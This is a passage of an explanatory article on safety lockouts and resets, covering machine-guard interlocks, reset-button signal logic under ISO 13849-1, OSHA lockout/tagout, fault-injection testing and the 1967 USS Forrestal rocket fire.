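# Physical Confirmation Before a Safety Lockout Is Cleared, in Weapons, Control Systems and AI-Enabled Command

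## Interlocks, lockouts and resets

A safety lockout keeps dangerous equipment disabled after a protective system has stopped it, or after someone has disabled it on purpose, until a deliberate act clears it. Factory machines, nuclear reactors, radiotherapy units, railways, chemical plants and weapons all have lockouts. Clearing one is a decision as well as a mechanical step, because the equipment can injure people again once it can run. In some designs a computer program makes that decision from the data it receives, while in others the lockout stays in place until a person turns a key, visits the equipment or takes a measurement. Designers of military command systems face the same choice where AI systems recommend, relay or carry out orders.

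Much of the vocabulary comes from factory machinery and can be explained with a robot arm that stacks boxes inside a fence with a single gate. The gate has an interlock, a device or piece of program logic that prevents a hazardous action unless stated conditions hold. *Safety of machinery* (2024), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on interlocks for gates, covers and other guards, defines the term more narrowly for machines, as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally for as long as the guard is not closed.

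The gate carries an actuator, which may be a shaped metal tongue, a magnet or a radio tag. A switch on the gatepost detects the actuator and sends a signal to the control system. When someone opens the gate, the actuator moves away, the signal changes and the control system stops the arm. Start commands have no effect while the gate is open.

### Trip, lockout, reset, restart

If a box jams and a worker opens the gate to free it, the arm stops. This is a trip, in which a protective system detects a fault or a danger and forces the equipment into a safe state. Photoelectric devices and pressure-sensitive mats can also cause trips, and *Introduction to machinery safety*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls them "trip systems". A nuclear reactor trip is also called a scram. *Scram*, a glossary entry from the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines it as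 the sudden shutting down of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods.

A lockout is the safe state that persists after the trip. People also set lockouts on purpose, typically before maintenance. HSE's *Safe interventions* explains that the power must then be kept off as well as switched off, for example with a mechanical break in the supply and a means of locking the break in place.

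A reset clears the lockout and permits a new start, but does not cause one. A separate command, the restart, sets the arm moving again. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop command must hold until someone releases the button by an appropriate operation, and releasing it must only permit the machine to restart. ISO treats gates in the same way: closing and locking the gate allows the arm to run but does not start it. The regulation does, however, allow a machine in automatic mode to restart after a stoppage without human intervention, provided that this creates no hazardous situation. Safety then depends largely on how the control system establishes that no hazard exists.

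The end of a lockout's trigger is weak evidence that the danger has passed, because at a gate or a light curtain the trigger can also end when somebody has just walked in. If the arm became ready again as soon as the gate closed, it could start with a worker inside, since the gate can swing shut behind them. A person who walks through a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, breaks the beams and trips the machine, but one step later the person is inside and the beams are whole again. The interlock setting on light curtains of the kind described in Airline Hydraulics' *What is a manual reset?* therefore keeps the control outputs off, even with every beam clear, until someone applies the reset. *Movable guards*, guidance from the safety equipment maker Pilz, likewise rules out an automatic restart once the protected field has cleared.

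Faults can also be intermittent. A loose wire can trip the machine and then make contact again, leaving the controller with a healthy signal and the fault unrepaired. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), a separate standard on unexpected start-up, lists several causes: a failure in the control system, an outside influence on it, an ill-timed action on a start control or a sensor, or the return of power after a cut. It records a significant number of hazardous events in which machines started unexpectedly after people had stopped them for diagnosis or repair. According to ISO, automation has made such events more likely, partly because "stopped" and "at rest" no longer mean the same thing. For example, an arm waiting for its next box looks just like one that has shut down.

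### What a reset has to establish

Before a lockout ends, it should be established that the cause of the trip is gone, that no one is in the danger zone (the area in which the machine can hurt someone), and that the reset request is deliberate and comes from someone entitled to make it. A control program can only infer these facts from sensor readings, messages and values in its memory, any of which may be out of date or may never have been true.

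In the case of the jammed box, an open gate caused the trip, and the program relies on one switch to detect that the gate has closed. A coin, adhesive tape, string or wire can make the switch indicate a closed gate while the gate is open. ISO lists these among the readily available objects people use to bypass interlocks, which it calls "defeat". If an internal fault such as an overheated motor caused the trip, the program may depend on a stored fault code, and erasing that code does not change the condition of the motor. By contrast, the procedure for isolating a machine in ISO's start-up standard includes a check of the machine itself. The person doing the work disconnects the power supplies, locks them off if necessary and releases or restrains any stored energy, then verifies, for instance by measuring, that these steps have worked. Measuring is useful because a switch in the "off" position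 does not prove that the circuit is dead.

It is harder to confirm that the danger zone is clear, because the gate switch does not detect people. HSE's *Hierarchy of risk reduction measures* notes that someone could inadvertently close an interlocked gate and start the machinery with a person still in the danger area. The trade magazine SHP warns of a similar case, a cage with a light curtain at its entrance and a reset button on a panel outside. It suggests adding a laser scanner or horizontal light curtains. Either would give the program a reading of the floor, but only of the part the beams cover. Under the Machinery Regulation on EUR-Lex, either the operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while anyone is there. If neither is applicable, the machine must give a warning, and people must have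 time to leave or to stop the start-up.

SHP's other suggestion, a key exchange, does not need a sensor to detect people. The worker takes a key from the control panel, and the machine cannot restart without it. That key opens the gate and stays trapped in the gate's lock, which releases a second key for the worker to carry inside. No one can remove the panel key and restart the machine until the second key is back in the gate. HSE ranks this arrangement above ordinary interlocked gates because the person in the danger area controls the risk throughout. But a colleague who follows the worker in without a key has no protection once the worker leaves and returns the second key, and a spare key defeats the system.

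The request reaches the program as a voltage on an input or a message over a network. A finger, a sleeve brushing the panel and a jammed button can all produce the same voltage. The regulation therefore requires controls whose hazardous effects can be caused only by a deliberate action. For mobile machinery it also requires steps, where necessary, against unauthorised use, and remote-controlled machines must respond only to signals from the intended control units. That last requirement identifies the control unit, not the person holding it. A password slightly reduces the number of people who could have made the request, but it still confirms only that somebody entered the right characters.

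In a software-only reset, program code checks every condition using stored or transmitted data and clears the lockout. A hardware-confirmed reset requires a physical act or an independent physical measurement that the software cannot produce. The key exchange is hardware-confirmed because no code can put a metal key back into a lock. The returned key is good evidence that its holder has left the cell, but it is no evidence that the jam has gone.

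### Error and spoofing

A software-only reset can wrongly clear a lockout through error or spoofing. In an error, the controller may act on stale data, such as a "zone clear" message that a scanner sent before a worker walked in. A bug may wipe the lockout from memory when the controller reboots, or an operator in front of two identical panels may reset the wrong cell. Spoofing means deliberately making a system accept a false signal as true. An intruder on the plant's network might send the controller a forged "gate closed" signal. The intruder might also leave the controller alone and show an honest operator an old picture of an empty cell, so that the operator presses the reset button.

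Defences against error work because accidental faults are unlikely to pass the check, but an attacker can design a false input that does. A checksum, for example, is a short number that the sender calculates from a message and the receiver calculates again on arrival. Random damage almost always makes the two numbers disagree; a 16-bit checksum misses roughly one garbled message in 65,536. A forger who knows the formula can calculate the correct checksum for any false message, so every forgery passes. Two sensors that must agree have much the same weakness. Independent faults seldom produce the same wrong reading at the same moment, but an intruder who can write to both channels can produce matching false readings at will. The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. This is a sound precaution against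 a lost connection, but it does not protect against someone who can imitate the signal.

Security measures have the opposite weakness. A cryptographic signature can show that a message came from the scanner in the cell and that nobody has altered it since. But if dirt on the lens keeps the scanner from detecting the worker, the signature will authenticate a false reading. The receiver may also accept a signed message that is hours old unless it checks when the scanner sent it.

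Engineering standards have tended to treat accidental failure and deliberate attack separately. ISO (2023), the standard on safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions into five performance levels according to the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Such a measure suits wear and chance faults but means little when a person has worked out how to forge a signal and can choose when to do it. The standard does not cover specific security measures, though it notes that security issues can affect safety functions. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, repeats this caveat in its commentary on the 2023 edition. The Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) goes further, requiring manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". Where the risks warrant it, control systems must also withstand reasonably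 foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation.

Physical devices can still be spoofed, as when a worker tapes a coin over a gate switch, usually to save time and without meaning any harm. To make this harder, designers can give actuators individual codes, so that each switch responds only to its own actuator. The ISO standard reserves its highest grade for devices with more than 1,000 code variations, and it has a chapter on reducing people's motivation to defeat interlocks. Even so, someone has to be at the gate to tape the coin, while a forged network message may not need anyone on site.

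### Failing safe and failing together

Equipment is fail-safe when its designers have arranged for the expected failures to leave it in a safe state. A gate switch is usually wired so that "closed" is the condition that needs an active signal. Current flows through the switch while the gate is closed, and opening the gate breaks the circuit. A cut wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply also breaks it, so each of these faults stops the arm. The Machinery Regulation requires that a machine with interlocking guards stop or be prevented from starting if a component is missing or fails. Some switches also force their contacts apart through rigid parts, so they don't rely on a spring that might break. Fail-safe design covers only the expected failures, and a short circuit between the two wires of a simple gate switch gives the controller the same signal as a closed gate. The principle applies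 to resets as well as trips, so a controller that loses its memory in a power cut should restart locked. It also requires that a safe state exist, as it does for a robot arm, which is harmless enough when stationary, but not for an aircraft that would have to stop in mid-air.

Common-cause failure occurs when one fault or one attacker defeats several protections that the designers had assumed were independent. Two switches on the gate are much safer than one only if their failures are unrelated, so that both would have to fail separately before the arm could move with the gate open. If both switches are mounted on the same bracket, one knock can misalign them together. If they share a power supply or report to the same faulty program, a single defect can disable both. ISO counts common-cause failure among the factors that determine how often a safety function fails dangerously. In response,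 its interlock standard recommends variety, including position switches that work by different mechanical actions and protections that draw on different sources of energy. Common-cause failure matters greatly for resets, because an operator who confirms on a screen that the cell is empty does not provide an independent check if the picture comes from the computer requesting the confirmation. One fault or one intruder can then make both the computer and the operator wrong about whether the cell is empty.

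### Four questions for any lockout

The same four questions apply to accidents and designs in systems as different as a factory cell and a missile: what locked, what cleared the lockout, what did someone or something physically check, and what did people or programs treat as true without checking? Suppose the worker is still freeing the box when the gate swings shut, and a colleague at the outside panel resets the machine and starts the arm. The control system had locked the arm when the gate opened, and the colleague cleared the lockout by pressing the reset button. The switch had physically checked the position of the gate. Nobody had checked that the cell was empty; the colleague believed it was because the gate was shut.

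## The reset button on a guarded machine

In the last example, the reset button worked as designed, but the arm still started with a worker in the cell. The manual reset clause in ISO 13849-1, the control-system standard with the five performance levels, sets conditions that make such an accident less likely.

Suppose the same cell has a second way in. Workers enter through the interlocked gate, and loaded pallets leave through an opening with a light curtain across it. A safety-rated programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery, cuts the power to the arm's motors when the gate opens or something breaks a beam. A reset button and a start button sit on a post outside the fence. According to DGUV's *Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), an information sheet on reset buttons, interlocked gates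 and light curtains that people can step past both need a manual reset in practice.

### What the standard requires

The sheet quotes the clause from the 2006 edition. The reset needs a separate, manually operated device, so neither closing the gate nor pressing the start button can reset the machine. It must work only if every safety function and safeguard is operational. If dirt on a lens makes the light curtain detect an obstruction, the reset button must have no effect, even if the gate tripped the machine. The reset must be a deliberate act, must not cause motion or a hazard by itself, and must leave the controller ready for a separate start command. The controller must accept the reset only when the operator releases the button.

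The button also has to be outside the danger zone, in a safe position with a good view for checking that nobody is inside, according to *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*, an article from the gate lock maker Fortress Safety. *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, part of the documentation for Phoenix Contact's PLCnext controller platform, calls for an unlimited view while the operator uses the button. The button also has to be out of reach from inside the cell. If a worker there can press it by stretching an arm through the pallet opening, a reset doesn't prove that the person who pressed it is outside the fence.

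ISO published the third edition of ISO 13849-1 in 2015 and replaced it with a fourth in 2023. IBF's clause comparison table, *New Standard EN ISO 13849-1:2023*, shows the manual reset moving from clause 5.2.2 to 5.2.2.3. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) describes the requirements for special functions such as the manual reset as familiar, but clarifies that the controller must monitor a change in the reset signal to prevent foreseeable misuse. DGUV explains that either pressing or releasing the button now counts as that change. For each safety function, designers must also write down the conditions that permit a restart. Phoenix Contact lists the 2023 edition as harmonised under the European Union's Machinery Directive, following a May 2024 notice, so manufacturers who follow it can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

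Emergency stops have separate standards, which agree with the Machinery Regulation. ISO 13850 requires the machine to stay stopped until someone resets the emergency stop, according to the American National Standards Institute. Under IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, the reset must only permit a restart, not cause one, according to a clause quoted in ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*. The IEC standard also requires someone to reset the stop by hand at the place where the stop command was given, so a colleague cannot release the button from the control room.

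The manual describes a ready-made program block that adds another step. When someone pulls the emergency stop button back out, the block keeps the safety output off until it receives a reset signal. The operator can then give a start command. A setting called S_AutoReset removes the wait for the reset signal. It is off by default, but a programmer can turn it on, and the buttons on the post will look the same.

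### Press or release

The reset button is a switch that joins two contacts when pressed. This applies 24 volts to an input on the controller, which reads the signal as high. Releasing the button separates the contacts, and the signal goes low. The controller samples the input many times a second, and its program can use the samples in three ways. Level-sensing logic resets the machine whenever the signal is high and the safeguards are in order. Rising-edge logic resets it only when the signal changes from low to high, and falling-edge logic only when the signal changes from high to low.

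The diagram shows the signal for a normal press, for a contact that welded shut during an earlier reset, and for a button that jams when the operator presses it and later springs free. A row of # marks means the signal is high.

```
                     trip        gate closed
                      v               v
Normal press     _____________________________####______________
Welded contact   ###############################################
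Jammed button    _____________________________############______

^           ^

press     comes free
```

The type of logic determines what happens to the lockout:

| Signal | Level-sensing | Rising edge | Falling edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal press | Resets at the press | Resets at the press | Resets at the release |
| Welded contact | Resets as soon as the gate closes | Does not reset | Does not reset |
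| Jammed button | Resets at the press, and after any later trip as soon as the gate closes, until the button comes free | Resets at the press, then not again until the button comes free and someone presses it | Resets only when the button comes free |

Level-sensing is the worst of the three. If the button's contact welds shut, the lockout ends whenever the gate closes, even if it closes behind a worker and nobody has touched the button. Some safety relays, which are small hard-wired alternatives to a safety controller, offer a choice of start modes. *21395-6NL-09 PNOZ s3*, the manual for one such relay, lists automatic, manual and monitored starts. The relay detects a short circuit in the start circuit only in the monitored mode.

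Choosing between the two edges is harder. Suppose the gate has swung shut behind the worker, the controller is waiting for a reset, and a forklift crushes the cable to the button so that its two wires touch. The signal goes from low to high and stays there. Rising-edge logic treats the change as a press and resets the machine. Falling-edge logic does not reset it, because the signal never drops. The main technical argument for the older, falling-edge rule is that a single fault usually changes the signal once, whereas a person pressing a working button changes it twice, and the second change shows that the contact can still open.

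Falling-edge logic can also fail if a second fault follows the first. In DGUV's fault analysis, a jammed button or a short circuit holds the signal high without resetting anything. If the button then springs free or a wire breaks while the controller is waiting, the signal drops and the controller may register the drop as a release. A brief pulse of electrical interference contains both edges, so it can cause an unwanted reset under either kind of logic. DGUV concluded that the choice of edge is not decisive, and that the controller must evaluate the signal's changes correctly and detect faults. The same analysis records an unwanted reset under rising-edge logic when the cable is crushed, so the conclusion holds for that fault only if designers rule it out, which DGUV says they can do by protecting the cable.

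The controller detects faults mostly by checking the reset signal when it should be low. If the signal is already high when the gate opens, nobody can be asking for a reset yet, so the controller should report a fault. CODESYS's *SF_ResetButton*, a program block for safety controllers, also checks timing. It typically accepts a press only if it lasts between 350 milliseconds and 2 seconds, and it does not allow a minimum below 100 milliseconds. PLCnext's *Additional signal sequence diagrams* shows a block with a similar window, which reports an error if the release comes too early or too late. The lower limit rejects most interference, and the upper limit rejects the signal from a button that jams and springs free a minute later. A cable that shorts and then breaks within a second could still pass.

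Makers of safety controllers treat the choice of signal edge differently. Schneider Electric uses the rising edge in one of its blocks and tells customers that the standard specifies the falling edge. It suggests additional measures, such as an extra stop function, and warns that the machine may start immediately in some circumstances. It also tells users to make sure nobody can enter the zone of operation during a reset. PLCnext's *Reset input* gives a similar notice and points customers who need the falling edge to a separate block. By contrast, ABB says in a one-line note that evaluating the rising edge "has the same quality" as evaluating the falling edge.

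ABB's claim is defensible for the faults its block detects. The block treats a constant high signal on the reset input as an error and keeps the safety output off until the signal goes low. It therefore detects a welded contact or a jammed button, but not a cable that shorts while the controller is waiting, so the claim holds only if the installer has protected the cable. Under the 2023 edition of the standard, resetting on the rising edge is no longer a departure. DGUV also describes a design in which the controller resets when the button is pressed but does not permit a start until the button is released. This gives the operator an immediate response and still prevents the arm from moving if the button is stuck.

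### A person hidden in the cell

The controller can detect only that someone pressed the reset button, so the operator has to check visually that the cell is empty. A stack of pallets can hide a crouching worker. ISO 13849-1 requires a special reset procedure where the operator cannot see the whole danger zone. According to Fortress Safety, the standard suggests a second reset button inside the cell.

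In the robot cell, the inner button would go on the far side of the pallets, where someone pressing it can see the blind corner. The worker who has freed the box walks there, checks that nobody else is present and presses the button. The worker then leaves, closes the gate and presses the outer button. The controller accepts the reset only if the buttons are pressed in that order and within a time limit. The limit is needed because someone could enter the cell after the worker turns away. A worker who leaves through the pallet opening will break the light curtain, so the program has to allow for one interruption on the way out. A second interruption should cancel the sequence, since it may mean that somebody has walked in.

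The procedure sends a worker into the cell instead of relying on a view from a distance. Reset buttons beside a roller coaster's track, like those on The Smiler in England, similarly bring staff to the stretch they need to inspect. But the procedure doesn't count the people inside, so a colleague lying under the conveyor depends on the worker looking there. Two people can also split the sequence if one presses the inner button and stays to finish a job while the other presses the outer one. Fortress Safety suggests replacing the buttons with radio-tag badges for customers who want to confirm that the same operator did both steps. Badges would reveal a split sequence unless the first person passed a badge through the fence. The key exchange described earlier is stronger in one respect, because every person who takes a key into the cell blocks the restart until that key comes back.

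Other measures don't rely on anyone's memory or attention. Designers can fit sloping surfaces so that nobody can stand in the hidden places, or install sensors that detect people throughout the cell. Fortress Safety considers these options unfeasible or too expensive in some large areas and in places with dust or process material. The inner button is cheaper, and although the order and the time limit exist only in the controller's program, a person still has to walk to the far corner and press the button.

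### Resets from a touchscreen or over a network

Many machines have a touchscreen for choosing programs and reading fault messages, and a reset icon costs almost nothing to add. On a long production line, a reset over the network saves a walk to every cell. Engineers disagree about whether either kind of reset should be acceptable.

Those in favour can cite DGUV, which treats the manual reset as a monitored start function that accompanies a safeguard but does not reduce risk on its own. Designers therefore need not give the reset signal its own performance level, provided that the controller evaluates the signal's changes properly. DGUV says a recommendation adopted by the European Commission supports this reading. On this view, the gate switch and the light curtain provide the protection, and a reset request can travel through ordinary equipment because the safety controller will reject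 it if either safeguard is open.

The opposing case rests on the clause itself, which requires a separate, manually operated device within the safety-related part of the control system. An icon usually belongs to the ordinary control system, and the same icon may appear on a tablet in an office with no view of the cell. PLCnext's *Fault avoidance* calls it essential to connect the reset input only to the signal of a manual reset device. It recommends further measures, such as requiring an additional start after the reset, if a signal comes from the standard controller. The 2023 edition of the standard also adds a clause on remote access, which, according to DGUV's summary, requires designers to limit such access by default so that it cannot endanger people who are in the hazard zone unnoticed.

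Edge detection and time limits help to distinguish a pressed button from a broken one, but they do little to show that a person pressed it. A program can imitate a good press exactly by setting a value to true, waiting one second and setting it back to false. A bug in the touchscreen's software could do this, as could an intruder on the plant's network or a scheduling routine that someone wrote to save time. A touchscreen reset is therefore a software-only reset even when a person touches the glass, because software produces the signal that reaches the safety controller. With a button wired to the safety controller's own input, somebody has to press the button or interfere with the wiring.

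How much this matters depends on what else shows that the cell is empty. DGUV considers special measures in the reset circuit unnecessary where the risk assessment does not require a manual reset, for example because suitable sensors detect people or the design keeps them out. A touchscreen reset adds little risk if a scanner covers the whole floor of the robot cell, but where the operator's view is the only check, it can remove that check without anyone noticing. Relying on a scanner is less certain when its detection software uses machine learning, because the 2023 edition's section on software has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

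### When a button is not enough: lockout/tagout

A worker replacing one of the arm's motors needs more protection than a tripped interlock can give. The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers such work in its lockout/tagout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147. Workers shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy sources and attach a padlock, or in some cases a warning tag, to each isolating device. The rule exempts minor servicing during normal production if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to production and the employer provides other effective protection. Freeing a jammed box might qualify, but replacing a motor would not.

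OSHA defines an energy isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, such as a manually operated circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or a line valve. The definition excludes push-buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices, because a stop button only changes a signal to the controller. The supply cable remains live up to the controller's output relays, and a welded relay or a programming error can reconnect it to the motors. A disconnect switch opens the supply circuit itself, so no signal from the controller can restore the power.

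Before starting work, an authorised employee must verify that isolation has succeeded. In OSHA's sample procedure, the worker checks that nobody is exposed, operates the normal start control or tests the equipment to confirm it will not run, then returns the control to "off". In the robot cell, pressing the start button could give false reassurance because, if the gate is open, the interlock will keep the arm still whether or not the disconnect switch has worked. Measuring the voltage at the motor terminals avoids this problem. Like ISO's start-up standard, OSHA's rule covers stored energy, such as compressed air in a gripper or a raised arm that could fall. If that energy could build up again, workers must keep verifying isolation.

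Clearing the lockout takes a physical act by a particular person. Bolt cutters can defeat a padlock, but nobody can cut one by mistake or from another building. Before removing the locks, workers inspect the area and make sure that everyone is safely positioned or out of the way. Each employee must then remove the lock they put on. Once the locks are off, the employer or an authorised employee must tell affected employees before anyone starts the machine. When several people share a job, each one fixes a personal lock, and the supply stays off until the last of them has finished. If someone goes home and leaves a lock in place, the employer may direct its removal, but only under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that the person is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and ensure that they know about the removal before they resume work.

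### Testing the reset with deliberate faults

A reset button that works every day may still fail dangerously when a wire shorts, and ordinary use will not reveal this. Engineers therefore validate the function by fault injection. They create each plausible fault on purpose and compare the controller's response with the one the design requires. ISO's 2023 edition provides for validation by analysis and by testing. Analysis comes first, since DGUV's comparison of the two edges is in effect a list of faults with a predicted result for each.

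The companion standard, ISO 13849-2, lists typical faults for mechanical, pneumatic, hydraulic and electrical parts, and the conditions under which designers may exclude a fault from consideration. A December 2025 draft of the next edition requires designers to justify and document every such exclusion. An engineer who relies on a protected cable to rule out a short circuit would have to record why the protection is adequate. The draft also adds a table of transmission errors, which is relevant to resets sent over a network, but removes an annex with a worked example of validating a system's behaviour under faults.

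A test for the robot cell might go as follows, with nobody inside and the arm mechanically restrained. The expected results for the button's signal assume falling-edge logic and the time limits that CODESYS gives as typical.

| Condition that the engineer creates | Required result |
|---|---|
| Join the button's two wires, then open and close the gate | No reset; the controller reports that the input was already high |
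| Join the wires while the controller waits for a reset, and leave them joined | No reset; an error after two seconds |
| Send a pulse of 50 milliseconds | No reset; an error because the pulse is too short |
| Disconnect one wire and press the button | No reset |
| Press and release the button with the gate open | No reset |
| Turn the power off and on with the gate closed | The lockout remains |
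| Hold the start button down and reset normally | The lockout ends, but the arm does not move until someone gives a new start command |

The last two tests check the program that responds to the button. Turning the power off and on can expose an automatic reset that someone enabled during commissioning and forgot. Pressing reset while holding down the start button shows whether the two functions are separate. In a carelessly written program, pressing reset while the start button is stuck would set the arm moving.

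In a further test, the engineer joins the two wires for one second and then separates them. The block will clear the lockout, an unwanted reset, because the signal is identical to a genuine press. Any time limits that rejected this signal would also reject real operators, so the installer has to prevent the fault by routing and protecting the cable suitably.

Electrical tests also don't check the view from the post. An engineer can check it by placing a dummy in each spot where a worker could stand, crouch or lie, and asking a colleague at the reset button whether they can see it. Any spot where the dummy is hidden needs an inner button, a scanner or a barrier that keeps people out.

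## USS Forrestal, 1967: safety devices removed before the aircraft reached the catapult

When a padlock on a disconnect switch holds a lockout in place, the lockout ends only when one particular person removes the padlock at the switch. The rockets aboard the American aircraft carrier USS Forrestal also had physical safety devices, but sailors could remove them anywhere on the ship. On 29 July 1967, off the coast of Vietnam, a Zuni rocket fired from a parked F-4B Phantom fighter and crossed a flight deck crowded with fuelled and armed aircraft. The fire and explosions that followed killed 134 people and injured 161.

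The next day the Navy appointed Rear Admiral Forsyth Massey to lead a board of investigation. Its members read about 1,900 statements from 136 people and produced some 7,500 pages, according to *The Impact of the USS Forrestal’s 1967 Fire on United States Navy* (Stewart, 2004), a thesis that draws on the board's report. The board had testimony, film and tests to show how the rocket fired, but much less evidence about one safety pin.

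### Two barriers in the firing circuit

The Zuni is an unguided rocket, five inches in diameter, whose motor ignites when it receives an electric current. The Phantom carried Zunis in pods of four, which hung from a triple ejector rack (TER) under the wing. The firing current had to pass from the aircraft through the rack and into the pod, and sailors could interrupt that path by hand in two places.

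One safeguard was the "pigtail", a short cable that plugged the rack into the pod. While it was unplugged, the circuit had a gap. The other was the TER pin. According to The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* (2019), the pin sat in the mechanism that timed the rockets' firing, and it blocked current from reaching them. The pin blocked the current by operating a switch, so it protected people only if the switch worked.

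The crew should have cleared both barriers at the catapult, the track that accelerates an aircraft to flying speed. The pin was supposed to stay in until seconds before launch. The instruction for the pigtail was "just before takeoff", which most people took to mean on the catapult, according to The National Interest. An aircraft on the catapult points out to sea, so a rocket fired by accident would land in the water.

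In machine safety terms, the unplugged pigtail and the fitted pin were a lockout. Plugging in the pigtail and pulling the pin was the reset, and the pilot's firing command was the restart. The crew could safely do the reset without checking the line of fire only if they did it at the catapult, where the aircraft pointed away from the ship.

### How the reset moved away from the catapult

About four weeks before the fire, the ship's Weapons Coordination Board discussed launch delays, which sometimes occurred because sailors had trouble fitting the pigtail while an aircraft waited on the catapult. The board agreed to let sailors connect it earlier, among the parked aircraft, and leave only the pin for the catapult. A memorandum dated 8 July went to the ship's operations officer but never to the captain, John Beling, whose approval the change required.

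The decision was less reckless than it looks in hindsight, since it kept one barrier, the pin, and left its removal in the right place. But the pin was a poor choice. *Unbroken Chain of Events* (Dollarhide, 2017), the account of a pilot who survived the fire, says that people thought the pin gave enough protection, although many already knew that it could fail when the wind caught its warning flag. The pin was therefore least reliable during a launch, when a carrier turns into the wind and speeds up. The wind over Forrestal's deck that morning was 32 knots.

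To save time, crews were also pulling the pins early, during the checks before the aircraft taxied, according to The National Interest, which draws on a book by Peter Davies. Different people supervised the pin and the pigtail, and the deck crews apparently did not know that both shortcuts were in use. Dollarhide adds that sailors did the final arming while aircraft were moving. The day before the fire, one of them caught his foot under a Phantom's wheel while arming rockets, and lost an arm when the aircraft rolled over him.

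The Navy's summaries disagree somewhat about whose failure this was. Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* concludes that an individual sailor's failure to follow procedure can defeat a robust system of controls. This describes the pigtail poorly, because the sailors who connected it early were doing what the ship's weapons board had agreed. The same summary lists waivers, improvised changes to procedure and poor communication up the chain of command, which fit the facts better. In *H-008-6*, Cox (2017), the director of the Navy's history office, quotes the investigators, who listed "poor and outdated doctrinal and technical documentation" at all levels of command as a contributing cause.

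### The power surge

The Phantom had flown a mission at seven that morning and returned with a bomb that had failed to release. Loading rocket pods saved time before the next launch at eleven. The crew had parked the aircraft at the rear right-hand corner of the deck, angled across the ship towards a row of A-4 Skyhawks. Its pilot, Lieutenant Commander James Bangert, was his squadron's safety officer and disliked the early arming. The In Compliance Magazine article *Was it the Radar?* says that his crew assured him the new procedure was approved, and that he took some comfort from the pin.

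Before connecting the pigtails, a crewman tested the armament circuits for stray voltage and found none. This was a physical measurement, which a software-only reset lacks. But the result applied only to the circuits at that moment, and the aircraft was about to switch power sources.

Bangert started his engines using a power cart on the deck. At about 10:51 he switched to the aircraft's own generators, which sent a surge through its wiring. He later testified that his master arming switch was off. In Compliance Magazine counts six interlocks that should have kept a firing command from reaching the pod, but little prevented a surge from jumping from the power line straight to the firing wire. Massey's board concluded that three components had failed together: an electrical disconnect in the pylon, the safety switch in the rack and a shorting device in the pod. The crew had already carried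 out at least half of the reset, and the surge then acted as the restart command.

The rocket struck a crewman and tore open the 400-gallon fuel tank of a Skyhawk about 100 feet away. Its warhead did not explode, but burning propellant lit the spilled fuel. At least one 1,000-pound bomb fell into the flames. It was more than ten years old and in poor condition, and the firefighters had trained with newer bombs that would have given them about ten minutes before exploding. This one exploded after 94 seconds and, according to Stewart, killed 27 firefighters. Eight more major explosions followed within minutes. Burning fuel poured through holes in the deck. Ninety-one of the dead were in compartments inside the rear of the ship, including 50 night crew who had been asleep.

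### What the board knew about the pin

The board could establish the time and place of the firing with some confidence. Bangert said he felt the rocket go as he switched the power over. A camera filming the front of the deck had recorded an odd flash, which Massey suspected was a reflection in the curved plastic window around the camera. According to In Compliance Magazine, he sent sailors to set off a strobe light at several points at the back of the ship, and the same flash appeared on film when they stood where the Phantom's wing had been. Tests on other Phantoms reproduced the surge. The timing of the firing, which matched the power change, is also the best argument against the theory, still repeated in engineering literature, that the ship's radar set off the rocket.

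No comparable evidence exists for the pin. The crew pushed Bangert's Phantom overboard while fighting the fire, so the investigators never saw the pin, the switch or the connector. They knew that pins of this type blew out in high winds and thought this one probably had. *In Compliance Magazine* states as fact that a crewman pulled the pin before engine start, without Bangert's knowledge. This matches *The National Interest*'s account of general practice on the ship, but the magazine also gives the wrong number for the Skyhawk that the board believed the rocket hit, so its details may be unreliable.

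A third possibility is that the pin made no difference. Admiral James Russell, who led a second panel on carrier safety, reportedly told the head of the Navy that the switch beneath the pin often shorted in bench tests, whether the pin was in or out. The three explanations point to different remedies:

| State of the pin | Why the barrier failed | Remedy for that failure |
|---|---|---|
| Blown out by the wind | Nobody noticed that it had gone | A pin that locks in place, and a check just before the power change |
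| Pulled early by the crew | Nothing prevented removal away from the catapult | A pin that releases only at the catapult |
| Still fitted | The switch passed current anyway | A better switch, with regular tests of the circuit |

An unplugged pigtail would have protected the ship in all three cases. The weapons board had given up that barrier and kept one that was harder to see, easier to defeat, and dependent on a small switch exposed to salt air.

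### Hardware that did not depend on position

Software could not have plugged in the pigtail or pulled the pin, so the reset on Forrestal was hardware-confirmed. It still failed, because a connected pigtail proved only that someone had been to the aircraft. Neither device was physically linked to the condition that mattered, which was whether the aircraft was on the catapult.

Designers could have made such a connection by adapting the key exchange from the robot cell, with a locked cap over the pod's socket and the only key chained to the catapult. This would have slowed launches, and crews had taken the shortcut to avoid slow launches. A determined crew could also have cut a second key, but somebody would have had to explain what it was for, whereas connecting the pigtail early only required a sailor to do a familiar job a few minutes ahead of time.

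MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, ranks ways of reducing risk. Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add engineered features or devices such as interlocks. Warning devices come next, and procedures, signs, training and protective equipment come last. The pin and the pigtail belong in the third group, but they depended on a rule about where to remove them. That rule was a procedure, so the arrangement was only as strong as a measure in the last group.

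### Fuzes that wait for the launch

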